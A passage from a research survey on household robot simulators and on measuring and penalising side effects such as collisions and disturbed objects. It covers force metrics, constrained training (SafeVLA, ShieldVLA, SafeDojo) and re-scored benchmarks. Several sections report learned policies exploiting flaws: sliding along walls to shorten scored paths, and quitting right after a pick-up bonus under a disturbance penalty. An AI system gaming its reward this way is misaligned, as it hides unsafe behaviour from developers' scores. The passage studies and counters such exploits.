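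Researchers' interests also affect what simulators leave out. Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* that work in Habitat and AI2-THOR has stressed realistic images and varied rooms, and paid less attention to how real robots move.

### Why simulated force is a poor measure of damage

A developer who wants to score damage might start with contact force, since physics engines already calculate it. The number is less informative than it looks. Suppose an arm knocks a mug of mass $m=0.3$ kg from rest to a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The average force is

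$$F=\frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in speed and $\Delta t$ is how long the contact lasts. If a hard arm touches a ceramic mug for one millisecond, the force is 150 newtons. Habitat 2.0 computes motion in steps of 1/120 of a second, and an engine that spreads the push over one such step would report 18 newtons. The mug and its speed are invented, but the problem is general. If the developer halves the time step, the reported force doubles, even though the mug moves off at the same speed.

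Adding up force over an episode can penalize light, steady contact more than a single hard blow. ManiSkill-HAB also fails a robot that exceeds 5,000 newtons in total while picking something up. Its episodes last 200 steps, at 20 steps per second. If the program adds the force once per step, a robot that leans on the counter with a steady 25 newtons reaches the limit after ten seconds, while one that strikes a cupboard once with 4,000 newtons stays below it. The total also depends on the number of steps per second. At Habitat 2.0's 30 steps per second, the leaning robot would reach 5,000 in under seven seconds.

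Shukla and colleagues also tried a stricter ceiling of 1,400 newtons, taken from industry safety standards. Performance dropped by 5 to 20%, depending on the task. Most of the successful episodes therefore used much less force than the original ceiling allows. It is harder to say whether they were safe, because a limit on force at one moment can't be directly converted into a limit on a running total.

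The harm a force does also depends on what it hits. Fan and colleagues set a ceiling of 200 newtons at any one moment, a force that would break a wine glass but not a solid table. They based the ceiling on a technical specification for contact between people and robots, and they describe it as a stand-in for use in simulators, not a certified safety limit.

Collisions also play out slightly differently in each simulator, so Shukla and colleagues found it extremely hard to run exactly the same episode in two of them. Force readings are therefore more useful for comparing two policies in one simulator than for predicting how many dishes a robot will break in a real kitchen.

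### Five simulators compared

The table adds two simulators to the three described so far. BEHAVIOR-1K, the benchmark of 1,000 household activities, runs on the OmniGibson simulator. RoboCasa simulates kitchens, and the table covers its larger version, RoboCasa-365. Each row describes a simulator together with its published benchmark tasks, because researchers can usually define stricter tasks on the same software.

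| Simulator | How the robot grasps | What a knock does to an object | Is contact force read? | Do side effects enter the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManipulaTHOR, built on AI2-THOR | A sphere at the end of the arm picks up any object it overlaps | The object moves and can push others | The engine computes forces, but the task checks whether objects moved | Not in the success rate, but a second rate counts successes without disturbance |
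| Habitat 2.0 | The nearest object within 15 cm snaps into the gripper and can't slip | The object moves and keeps its shape | Yes, added up over the episode | Only through a ceiling of 5,000 newtons |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, on OmniGibson | The robot can drop what it holds | The object moves, and DamageSim can add a damage score | Yes, by DamageSim | No, only the final state of the objects named in the goal counts |
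| RoboCasa-365 | The gripper holds the object by contact, and the object can slip | The object moves, and DamageSim can add a damage score | Yes, but the standard score doesn't use it | No, the score is a yes or no for the task |
| ManiSkill-HAB | The gripper has to take hold of the object physically | The object moves but doesn't break | Yes, added up over the episode | Only through ceilings of 5,000 newtons for picking up, 7,500 for placing, and 10,000 for opening and closing |

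Researchers chose the simple grippers deliberately. *Habitat 2.0* describes grasping as an open research problem and says that work on it should mature separately before grasping becomes part of long household tasks. In AI2-THOR, *Object Manipulation via Visual Target Localization* (2022) uses a "magnetic" gripper that holds whatever it touches, so that the researchers could concentrate on exploration, navigation and planning.

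ManipulaTHOR is an early exception to scoring by completion alone. In 2021, Ehsani and colleagues reported the rate of success without disturbance alongside the ordinary success rate, so readers could see the difference between the two, even though training did not reward the policy for reducing it. Fan and colleagues mention a similar exception for RoboCasa, where the developers of a method called OmniGuide reported whether the arm had hit anything.

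ManiSkill-HAB goes further by making force limits part of the success condition. The original apartment tasks had no force limit for opening and closing doors and drawers, so Shukla and colleagues added one for safety. Exceeding this limit was the main reason their policies failed at these tasks. Many of the failed attempts would presumably have counted as successes under the original rules.

A force ceiling still misses a lot, including dropped objects. In the grocery task, ManiSkill-HAB's policies released objects within 15 cm of the goal about as often as they let go from farther away and let them drop into place. Both counted as success, and because nothing in ManiSkill-HAB breaks, a dropped jar counted the same as a placed one. This problem comes as much from the reward as from the missing breakage. The simulator records where the robot lets go, so a developer could penalize the drop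 without modelling broken glass.

Shukla and colleagues used this record to sort demonstrations. In the rooms used for training, a policy trained only on careful placements placed objects about 3.2 times as often as it dropped them. One trained only on drops dropped objects about 2.2 times as often as it placed them. Choosing better demonstrations changed how the policy behaved but didn't eliminate the drops.

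Their experiments also skip the robot's travel between tasks. The program moves it instantly from the fridge to the table, so it can't knock anything over on the way.

### Sliding along walls

In all the cases so far, the simulator or the score leaves something out. A policy can also learn to depend on incorrect physics. The clearest household example is in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, where Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether the policies that did best in Habitat also did best on a real robot. The task was to drive to a point, given its distance and direction.

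In Habitat, a robot that drove into an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes steering smoother for human players. The policies learned to exploit this by driving the robot into an obstacle at an angle so that it would slide around it.

Habitat's method of measuring distance made sliding along walls more rewarding. It measured each move as a straight line from the robot's old position to its new one. When the robot slid around a corner, that line could pass through the wall, making the recorded path shorter than any a real robot could have driven. The shorter path raised the robot's SPL, the score that weights success by path length. A real robot's bump sensors would have stopped it at the wall.

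The researchers measured the effect in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, where they set up cardboard obstacles in three layouts. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine policies, which differed in their sensors and training settings, each drove five routes per layout three times, for a total of 405 runs on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and 405 in simulation. The real runs took about 40 hours and needed a person to watch them. The researchers capped collisions at 40 per real run to protect the robot.

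They then calculated the correlation between each policy's simulated and real results. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

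The researchers then turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the simulated robot's movements. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no added error, at 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. Judged by SPL, nine of the 36 pairs of policies had originally ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality. After the change, five did. The researchers hadn't retrained any of the policies, so the improvement came entirely from changing the simulator's settings.

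The improvement may be overstated because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and room for which they reported the result. The correlation would probably be lower in another building or with another robot.

The experiment also gives stronger evidence about testing with sliding than about training with it. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the three policies they trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The best single policy, with an SPL of 0.74, was trained without sliding. The two groups also differed in how much movement error they trained with, so the averages don't show how training with sliding affects real-world performance.

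The researchers' tests on scans of furnished buildings give better evidence that policies depended on sliding. When they turned sliding off, the average SPL of the three policies trained with it fell from 0.61 to 0.34, while the average for the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Perhaps a room with a few cardboard boxes gave the robot fewer chances to take shortcuts by sliding than a furnished home would.

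A penalty for touching walls might discourage sliding, but the direct remedy is to make the simulated robot stop at the wall.

### Later shortcuts in movement and grasping

Kadian and colleagues added a setting to Habitat that turns sliding off, but six years later sliding was still on by default. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) report a consensus among researchers that it should be off. All but a couple of the published codebases they checked turned it off.

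One exception was FGPrompt, a method for driving to the place shown in a photograph. It attracted attention because a small network, trained only by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 92% of episodes. A larger network called DEBiT, which first learned to compare images, reached 94%. Monaci and colleagues trained and tested both designs under the same conditions. With sliding on, the FGPrompt design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5%. Turning sliding off widened the gap from about 7 percentage points to 50, with the FGPrompt design at 31.7% and DEBiT at 81.7%.

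Part of that drop reflects a harder task rather than a policy exploiting the flaw, because without sliding, a robot that hits a wall often gets stuck and has to turn before it can continue. The higher score still depended on a kind of movement that a real robot doesn't have. Monaci and colleagues also found that a policy trained with sliding learned to interpret images less well, although some of this skill carried over when they moved the trained vision network to the setting without sliding.

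*EmbodiedSplat* (2025) uses iPhone recordings to build a simulated copy of the place where a robot will work, trains the robot's policy further in that copy, and measures how well the simulated results match real ones.

In grasping, the designers usually built in the shortcut themselves, and it is less clear that the policy is exploiting a flaw. Szot and colleagues removed the cameras from a robot that had to pick an object from a cluttered surface, leaving it only the position of its arm and the coordinates of the object. The robot succeeded in 78% of episodes in rooms it hadn't trained in by moving slowly and feeling its way, although they had expected it to crash into the clutter. It exceeded the force limit twice as often as a robot with cameras and picked up the wrong object three times as often.

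This strategy works better in Habitat 2.0 than it would in a real kitchen because the simulator gives no penalty for light contact and the object jumps into the gripper from up to 15 cm away. The contact is realistic enough, since a real arm could also feel its way across a counter. A developer could discourage it by penalizing every touch, but removing the jump into the gripper would require changing the simulator.

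ManiSkill-HAB removes such help. Its policy for closing a fridge succeeded in 87% of episodes in the training rooms but in none in the rooms reserved for testing, where the open door rests against a wall and the arm can't reach the handle. Shukla and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise with the snapping gripper, so a developer who tested only in the simpler simulator would have missed it.

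## Training experiments that penalise disturbance

Penalising a robot for disturbing objects doesn't require a model of breakage. Ni and colleagues tested such a penalty in 2021 and 2022 with the kitchen robot that pushed the coffee maker off the counter. Their policies are small by current standards, but the experiments varied the reward, the amount of practice and the robot's freedom of movement, so the results help to explain why the robot knocked things over.

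In each episode, the robot had to drive to an object, pick it up and carry it to a given position. The researchers trained their policies in 19 simulated kitchens, tuned the settings in five more, and took their main results from another five. In these test kitchens, the robot carried kinds of objects it had never carried in training, such as eggs, pans and soap bottles. Each main result averages five training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can go unusually well or badly.

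The rate of success without disturbance is a safe success rate that counts only one side effect, a total displacement of more than about 1 cm.

### More practice without a penalty

Ni and colleagues started from the retrained ManipulaTHOR policy, which had a success rate of 61.7% and a rate of success without disturbance of 29.8%. They gave the policy a larger image-processing network, told it which action it had just taken, changed how it received the goal's position, and trained it for 45 million steps instead of 20 million. The success rate rose by 21 percentage points to 82.7%, but the rate of success without disturbance rose by less than six points, to 35.5%.

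Unsafe successes rose from 31.9% to 47.2% of all episodes. The share of deliveries that disturbed something also rose slightly, from 52% to 57%. If the robot disturbed things only because it had too little training, that share should have fallen as training continued. The comparison is imperfect because the extra successes may have come from harder episodes, with longer routes or more clutter.

### How the penalty works

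Ni and colleagues changed the reward at each step to

$$r'_t=r_t+\lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the original task reward, $d_t$ is the total distance of all objects except the target from their starting places, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. They set $\lambda$ to 15 after trying several values in the tuning kitchens. At that weight, pushing a chair half a metre costs the robot 7.5, and pushing it back earns the robot 7.5.

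Without a discount, all the intermediate distances cancel when the penalties are added up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda(d_{t-1}-d_t)=\lambda(d_0-d_T)=-\lambda d_T$$

The last step holds because nothing has moved at the start, so $d_0=0$. The penalty depends only on where things are at the end of the episode. Ni and colleagues saw their best policies move something and return it in about 5% of test episodes.

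Because of the 0.99 discount, a robot that moves the chair and returns it 20 steps later gets back only about 6.1 of the 7.5 it lost, a net loss of about 1.4. This gives the robot a mild reason to leave the chair alone if it can, and to return it quickly if it can't.

Distance moved is a rough proxy for harm. A robot that cracks a cup without moving it receives no penalty. If a wine glass tips over and ends up 5 cm away, the penalty is 0.75, a tenth of the penalty for moving the chair, although the glass is far more likely to break.

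### Penalising disturbance from the start

Using this reward from the first step of training produced policies that collected the pick-up bonus and then stopped. The researchers trained four versions of the policy with five seeds each, and 16 of the 20 runs ended with a success rate below 10%. In those 16 runs, the robots picked up the target in 94.1% of episodes and stopped within about seven steps.

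The plain version averaged 18.0% success and 10.5% success without disturbance, the latter less than a third of the 35.5% that the same design reached with no penalty. The worst version, which was also trained to predict whether its next action would move an object, succeeded in 1.4% of episodes. This extra training had helped slightly when there was no penalty, so perhaps a robot that was better at predicting disturbances gave up sooner.

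A reward that favours careful delivery can still teach a robot to quit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 15 points for each metre it displaces other objects. A beginner might deliver one mug in 20 attempts and displace objects by 20 cm on average. It would then average $0.5-3=-2.5$ points by carrying on and 0 by stopping. With the same reward, a practised robot that delivers 80% of its mugs and displaces objects by 10 cm would average $8-1.5=6.5$ points by carrying on. The beginner learns to stop before it is skilled enough for delivery to be worthwhile.

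If inexperience explains this gaming of the corrected reward, changing when the penalty begins may matter more than changing the amounts.

### Letting the robot knock things over first

As a remedy, Ni and colleagues trained for 20 million steps without the penalty and then for 25 million with it. The total amount of training was the same as before.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Unsafe success |
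|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no penalty, 20 million steps | 61.7% | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| Improved policy, no penalty, 45 million steps | 82.7% | 35.5% | 47.2% |
| Improved policy, penalty from the start, 45 million steps | 18.0% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Improved policy, penalty after 20 million steps, 45 million in total | 80.1% | 46.5% | 33.6% |

The policies penalised from the start had the fewest unsafe successes, but only because they rarely delivered anything. The two-stage policies lost less than three points in overall success and gained 11 points in success without disturbance. Their results also varied less between seeds.

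This is a good argument for letting a simulated robot break things without penalty early in training. It needs many bad deliveries to learn what a good one requires, and those attempts would be expensive in a real kitchen. The argument doesn't justify omitting the penalty throughout training, since the policies that never faced one kept disturbing things for 45 million steps. A robot might also gain the basic skill in other ways, such as copying demonstrations before any penalty applies.

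Even after two-stage training, 42% of deliveries disturbed something. Many of these disturbances were fairly small. If up to a metre of total displacement is acceptable, the best two-stage policies succeed in about 80% of episodes, though a metre is enough for a mug to fall from a counter to the floor.

### The reward compared with the arm and camera

To overcome the limits of the arm and camera, the researchers added actions for turning both. All the improved policies above could use these actions. The *Appendices for Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* compare robots with and without them in the five tuning kitchens. All the policies compared were trained with the disturbance-prediction exercise, and the figures show how often the robots succeeded without disturbance.

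| | Task reward only | Two-stage training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original arm and camera actions | 16.3% | 26.2% |
| Freer arm and camera | 17.0% | 29.7% |

Adding the penalty raised the rate by 10 to 13 points. Giving the arm and camera more freedom of movement raised it by 0.7 points with the task reward alone and by 3.5 points with the penalty. This suggests that the robot could already have avoided some of the objects it hit, and that it used the extra freedom to avoid them mostly when disturbance was penalised. The best policies almost always began an episode by looking down.

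The size of the penalty's effect is less certain. The policies without a penalty seem to have trained for 20 million steps, compared with 45 million for the others. Training for another 25 million steps without a penalty added about three points in the test kitchens, so longer training probably explains some, but not most, of the 10 to 13 point difference.

The biggest gap remained even with both the penalty and the freer robot. In the tuning kitchens, 78.5% of episodes succeeded, but only 29.7% succeeded without disturbance. The robot still had to avoid objects using a single depth camera and its memory of earlier images, so poor awareness of obstacles is a plausible cause. A larger penalty, more practice or better sensors might also have helped, but the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

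Disturbing objects didn't always help the robot complete its task. In one example, a robot trained without a penalty spent so many steps pushing against chairs and a bowl that it ran out of time before picking up its mug. The original reward already encouraged avoiding the chairs, but the robot hadn't learned how.

The same method reached 47.1% success without disturbance in the test kitchens and 29.7% in the tuning kitchens, so the result depends heavily on the rooms. The results from five seeds show how much the training varies, but five kitchens are too few to give a good estimate of how often the robot would disturb things in other homes.

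### Setting a limit instead of a price

It is hard to say how much task reward a metre of displacement should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer set a limit on the side effects instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $c_t$ is the cost of any side effect at step $t$, $b$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many episodes. A common way to solve this is to train the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost and adjust $\lambda$ along the way:

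$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha(J_C-b)\}$$

$J_C$ is the average total cost of the current policy, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. If the robot causes more side effects than the limit allows, $\lambda$ rises. If it stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training gives more weight to the task again.

Ni and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained reinforcement learning method, did much worse than their two-stage training. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ starting at 1, it reached 30.8% success and 15.2% success without disturbance. With $\lambda$ starting at 15, every run ended with a success rate of zero.

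These failures probably stem as much from the researchers' setup as from the method itself. They set the limit on total displacement at zero. Displacement can't be negative, so the robot could never get below the limit and the penalty weight could never fall. The method also had no penalty-free stage, so it faced the same problem as the policies penalised from the start. A fairer comparison would have given it the same 20 million steps of penalty-free practice and a limit above zero.

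### SafeVLA and Safety-CHORES

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a VLA model in a more favourable set-up. Training began with SPOC, a policy that had already learned household tasks by imitation in simulation. $\lambda$ started at 0.001, and the limit was 20% of the cost at which a policy trained only for success had settled. For finding an object, this allowed about 2.3 violations per episode.

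To train and test the policy, they built Safety-CHORES, a set of tasks in AI2-THOR. The robot has to find an object, pick up an object in front of it, or do both, and each episode lasts at most 600 steps. The researchers drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and tested the policies in homes they had kept out of training. The simulator adds a cost of 1 whenever it detects one of five violations:

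- The robot collides with something in a tight corner, where much of the floor around it is blocked.
- It hits an object that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- It touches and disturbs an object in a cluster of movable things.
- An unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, shifts or falls. To find such objects, the program gives every object a tiny push, checks which ones move, and then puts everything back.
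- The robot touches and disturbs an item on a list of dangerous equipment, which includes handsaws and, less usefully for a home, grenades.

These checks need information that only a simulator has, such as the exact position of every object and what would happen if something nudged it.

The results below give the success rate first, then the average cost per episode. The FLaRe method continues training a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for task success.

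| Task | SPOC, before reinforcement learning | FLaRe, success only | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA cut the cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. This is the fall in the total for the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the third task, which has a very high cost. They also report that success rose by 3.85%, which is about three percentage points.

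Training for success alone slightly reduced safety violations in the two simpler tasks but tripled them in the combined one. The clearest sign of a problem with the reward comes from a test where the task was practically impossible. The FLaRe policy caused an average of 71.7 violations per episode, against 14.6 for SPOC and 2.2 for SafeVLA. These violations didn't help the robot succeed, but FLaRe's reward gave it no reason to stop trying, so it kept colliding with things.

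SafeVLA usually searched cautiously for a while and then stopped moving. Stopping was wrong in Ni and colleagues' kitchens, where the robot could have delivered the object, but it is sensible when the robot can't do the task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a later study that uses SafeVLA policies, reports safety cost together with success and episode length, because a low cost can come from a safer route or from an episode that ended too soon. Quitting early can't explain most of SafeVLA's improvement in the ordinary tasks, because its success rate didn't fall.

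Some violations also seem to come from clumsiness. The FLaRe policy's costs tended to be higher in episodes that it failed, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. A robot that wedges itself in a corner, for example, causes many violations and doesn't finish its task. For SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18. Zhang and colleagues treat this as no correlation because it narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance, but a weak link seems more likely than none.

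#### Fixed and adjustable penalties

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that kept violations within the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. This seems to contradict Ni and colleagues, whose fixed penalty easily beat the adjustable one. The results probably differ because SafeVLA started with a policy that already had basic skills, and its limit was loose enough for $\lambda$ to fall as well as rise. Violations usually dropped below the limit within about a million training steps, and the success rate kept improving afterwards. A stricter limit of 10% reduced violations further but lowered the success rate somewhat.

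The robot also needed to encounter hazards during training. When the researchers trained the same method in simple one-room homes without the difficult corners and unstable objects, the average cost in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. This supports letting robots break things in simulation, where no real objects are damaged, because a policy needs to make mistakes in training to learn to avoid them.

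#### What the cost counts

The headline reduction came more from fewer collisions with walls and furniture than from fewer broken belongings. In a breakdown that appears to cover the object-finding task, tight corners and objects out of view accounted for 96% of the FLaRe policy's violations. SafeVLA reduced violations of these two kinds from 11.5 per episode to 1.6. Violations involving clusters of objects and unstable objects fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065 but remained rare.

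Each violation counts the same, so scraping a wall twice is penalised more than knocking a knife off a table once. Zhang and colleagues weighted violations equally because severity depends on the setting, and they leave other weightings to future work. The limit also applies to the average across episodes, so a limit of two allows two violations in every episode, or 20 in every tenth episode and none in the others. In practice, SafeVLA did reduce the extremes. In the episodes the researchers plotted, none of its runs had more than 10 violations, and its worst run had about a thirty-fifth as many as FLaRe's worst.

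The researchers tested whether the policy's caution carried over to five kinds of violation not used in training, such as any object falling. The cost of these violations was 0.5 per episode, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, at least 95% of the violations in each new category also counted under one of the original five, so this is weak evidence that the policy had learned about new dangers. When the researchers changed the colours of the walls, floors and other surfaces, the cost in the combined task rose to 15.3, nearly twice the usual level. They also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, but give no counts of its successes or collisions.

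### Successors in 2026

Zhang and colleagues report success and cost separately, so their results don't show how many episodes succeeded without a violation. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) give this figure for two of the tasks. A policy without constraints found an object with no violation in 45% of episodes, compared with 59% for SafeVLA. For finding and picking up an object, the figures were 15% and 34%. The costs they measured for SafeVLA are close to those Zhang and colleagues reported, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. If so, almost a third of SafeVLA's successes in the first task and almost half in the second involved at least one violation.

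Tayal and Nambi blame part of this on the way constrained training mixes the reward and the cost at every step. A robot in the middle of an empty room still trains under a general pressure towards caution, while a robot about to hit something may still gain from progress on the task. Their method instead estimates the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from its current state $s$:

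$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. If the safety estimate for the robot's intended action is well above zero, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise it uses only the safety estimate, so the robot learns to get out of danger before pursuing the task.

ShieldVLA succeeded without violations in 68% of object-finding episodes and 49% of the combined ones, 9 and 15 points more than SafeVLA. These gains are larger than the variation across ShieldVLA's three training runs, which had standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. On a different simulated robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the same safety estimate but used it as an ordinary adjustable penalty. Success without collisions fell from 54% to 33%, so the separation itself seems to matter.

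Their source for the margin is less convincing. A vision-language model rates dangers such as nearby fragile objects from images, and the researchers calibrate its ratings against a yes-or-no record of whether anything unsafe happened in the episode. In the combined task, replacing the model's ratings with a simple collision signal from the simulator raised the rate of success without violations from 49% to 60%, but also raised the average cost. They haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

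*VLSA* (2025) argues that retraining a large policy for safety takes a lot of computation, and that constraints learned this way discourage violations but do not rule them out. SafeVLA's training ran for 15 to 25 million steps on eight high-end graphics processors. *VLA-Stem* (2026) leaves the VLA model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning only to train a small safety module beside it.

#### The same starting policy with and without a cost

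*SafeDojo* (2026) contains a more direct test of the reward. It uses SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. All the policies started from the same VLA model, which had copied only demonstrations without collisions. With obstacles near the target, the results were as follows:

| Further training | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|
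| None | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| SafeVLA's constrained training | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo's constrained training | 64.5% | 53.3% |

A quarter of the starting policy's successes involved a collision even though none of its demonstrations did, so careless demonstrations can't fully explain collisions in policies that learn by imitation. The robot may drift into positions the demonstrations never covered and have no example of how to get out.

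Reinforcement learning for success alone barely changed the rate of success or the rate of success without collision. Adding SafeVLA's constraint did not change the success rate but raised the rate of success without collision by five percentage points, which is good evidence that the reward accounts for part of the problem. The gain was about six points when the obstacles were farther away, in positions that none of the policies had trained on.

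SafeDojo's method uses a learned video model to predict what the robot's camera would see after each series of movements. The policy practises in these predictions, with separate estimates of progress and of contact with an obstacle. To learn those estimates, the system needed 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks. With the farther obstacles, the method's advantage over SafeVLA disappeared: its rate of success without collision was 49.6%, against 49.5% for SafeVLA.

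The starting value of $\lambda$ still mattered as much as it had for Ni and colleagues. On one task, the rate of success without collision was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value.

Removing the safety constraint also lowered ordinary success in tests on the same task. *SafeDojo* attributes this to collisions that block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away. In such cases, a penalty can help the robot do the task by discouraging a route that only looks like a shortcut. However, the training signal records only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so brushing against a glass receives the same penalty as smashing it.

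## Re-scoring existing benchmarks for side effects

Most of the constrained-training experiments used policies that researchers had trained for those experiments, on tasks chosen because they contain hazards. The results don't show how often published policies, which developers compare by success rate, cause side effects on ordinary tasks. Researchers can measure this without new tasks or training by running a published policy on an unchanged standard benchmark, recording how everything moves, and scoring the recording for side effects afterwards.

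In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan and colleagues re-scored two existing benchmarks for side effects, using 24 policies. They ran 18 on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and nine on RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, with three run on both. Each tabletop policy ran for 800 episodes across four groups of ten tasks, and each kitchen policy ran for 900 across 18 kinds of task.

### Eight rules and when they apply

At each step, the program records the position and tilt of objects, the contact forces and the strain on the robot's joints. Fan and colleagues then check the recording against eight rules:

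| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Force of any contact | 200 newtons |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° from its starting position |
| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Twisting load on a joint | 87 newton-metres |
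| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

An episode counts as safe if the robot breaks none of the rules that apply to the task. A rule doesn't apply if the task requires breaking it. Opening a drawer requires pressing on furniture and moving part of it, so neither the arm–furniture rule nor the movement rule applies. The tilt rule also doesn't apply to an empty bowl or a sealed carton, because neither can spill.

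Fan and colleagues use labels to determine which rules apply to each task. The labels describe what the robot has to do and what kind of object it handles. A rule applies if the task has all the labels the rule requires and none that cancel it. Between three and seven rules apply to each task.

This avoids false alarms but misses some damage, because a cancelled rule stays off for the whole episode. In one task, the robot has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Closing the door moves part of the microwave, so the movement rule is off from the start. The robot could push a bowl across the table on its way to the microwave, and the episode would still count as safe unless the push broke another rule.

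Using the simulator's own record avoids the errors of a judge that watches the robot on camera. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which thirteen vision-language systems judged whether a robot had completed its task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Success conditions can also be wrong. The paper cites an analysis of failed episodes in which about a quarter involved a condition that the instruction didn't mention or a test that contradicted the instruction.

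### Measuring how badly a rule was broken

The safety rate treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. To separate them, Fan and colleagues score the depth of each violation from 0 to 1. For a rule that sets an upper limit, the score is

$$d=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\max(0,\,x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right)$$

where $x$ is the highest reading in the episode, $\tau$ is the limit and $s$ is a level that counts as severe. For contact force, $\tau$ is 200 newtons and $s$ is 400. The two contacts score

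$$\frac{201-200}{400-200}=0.005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\left(1,\frac{500-200}{400-200}\right)=1.$$

Each episode receives the score of its worst violation, and safe episodes score 0. A policy's Violation Severity Index is the average score over all its episodes.

The index is useful for comparing violations of the same rule, up to the severe level, but less useful for comparing violations of different rules. The severe level for movement is 1 cm, so a robot that pushes a bowl that far across a table scores 1, the same as a robot that strikes a cupboard with 400 newtons. Ni and colleagues only began counting disturbances at about 1 cm. Fan and colleagues say that the severe levels don't represent equal amounts of harm, so a policy with a higher index hasn't necessarily done more damage.

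### Successful policies that break rules

Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes but still broke a rule in 18–28% of episodes. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38–56% of its successful episodes.

The table shows a few of the policies.

| Policy | Success | Safety | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop** | | | | |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% |
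| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% |
| **Kitchen** | | | | |
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

The ranking of the policies depends on the measure. GR00T-N1.7 succeeds far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but has a lower safety rate. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first of the nine kitchen policies by success and sixth by safety. It has the highest rate of unsafe success but also the highest rate of safe success.

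A policy that often fails can have few unsafe successes because it rarely succeeds. π0 has the lowest rate of unsafe success in the kitchen, yet it broke a rule in 56% of its episodes and has the highest severity index of the nine policies. A developer who chose a policy by its rate of unsafe success alone would favour one that rarely finishes a task and often hits things.

The results give some support to both explanations of the damage. Clumsiness does not seem to be the whole cause, because policies that succeed more often would then be safer. Among the five kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested from the same starting scenes, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the safety rate stayed between 49% and 52%. Nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the more capable policies were no more careful in the tasks they completed.

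Failed episodes were more dangerous than successful ones. Across the 18,000 episodes that Fan and colleagues pooled, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. Harder kitchen tasks don't fully explain the difference, because even within the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 broke a rule in about two-thirds of its failed episodes and 46% of its successful ones. When a robot misses its grasp and drives its hand into the counter, the collision doesn't help it complete the task.

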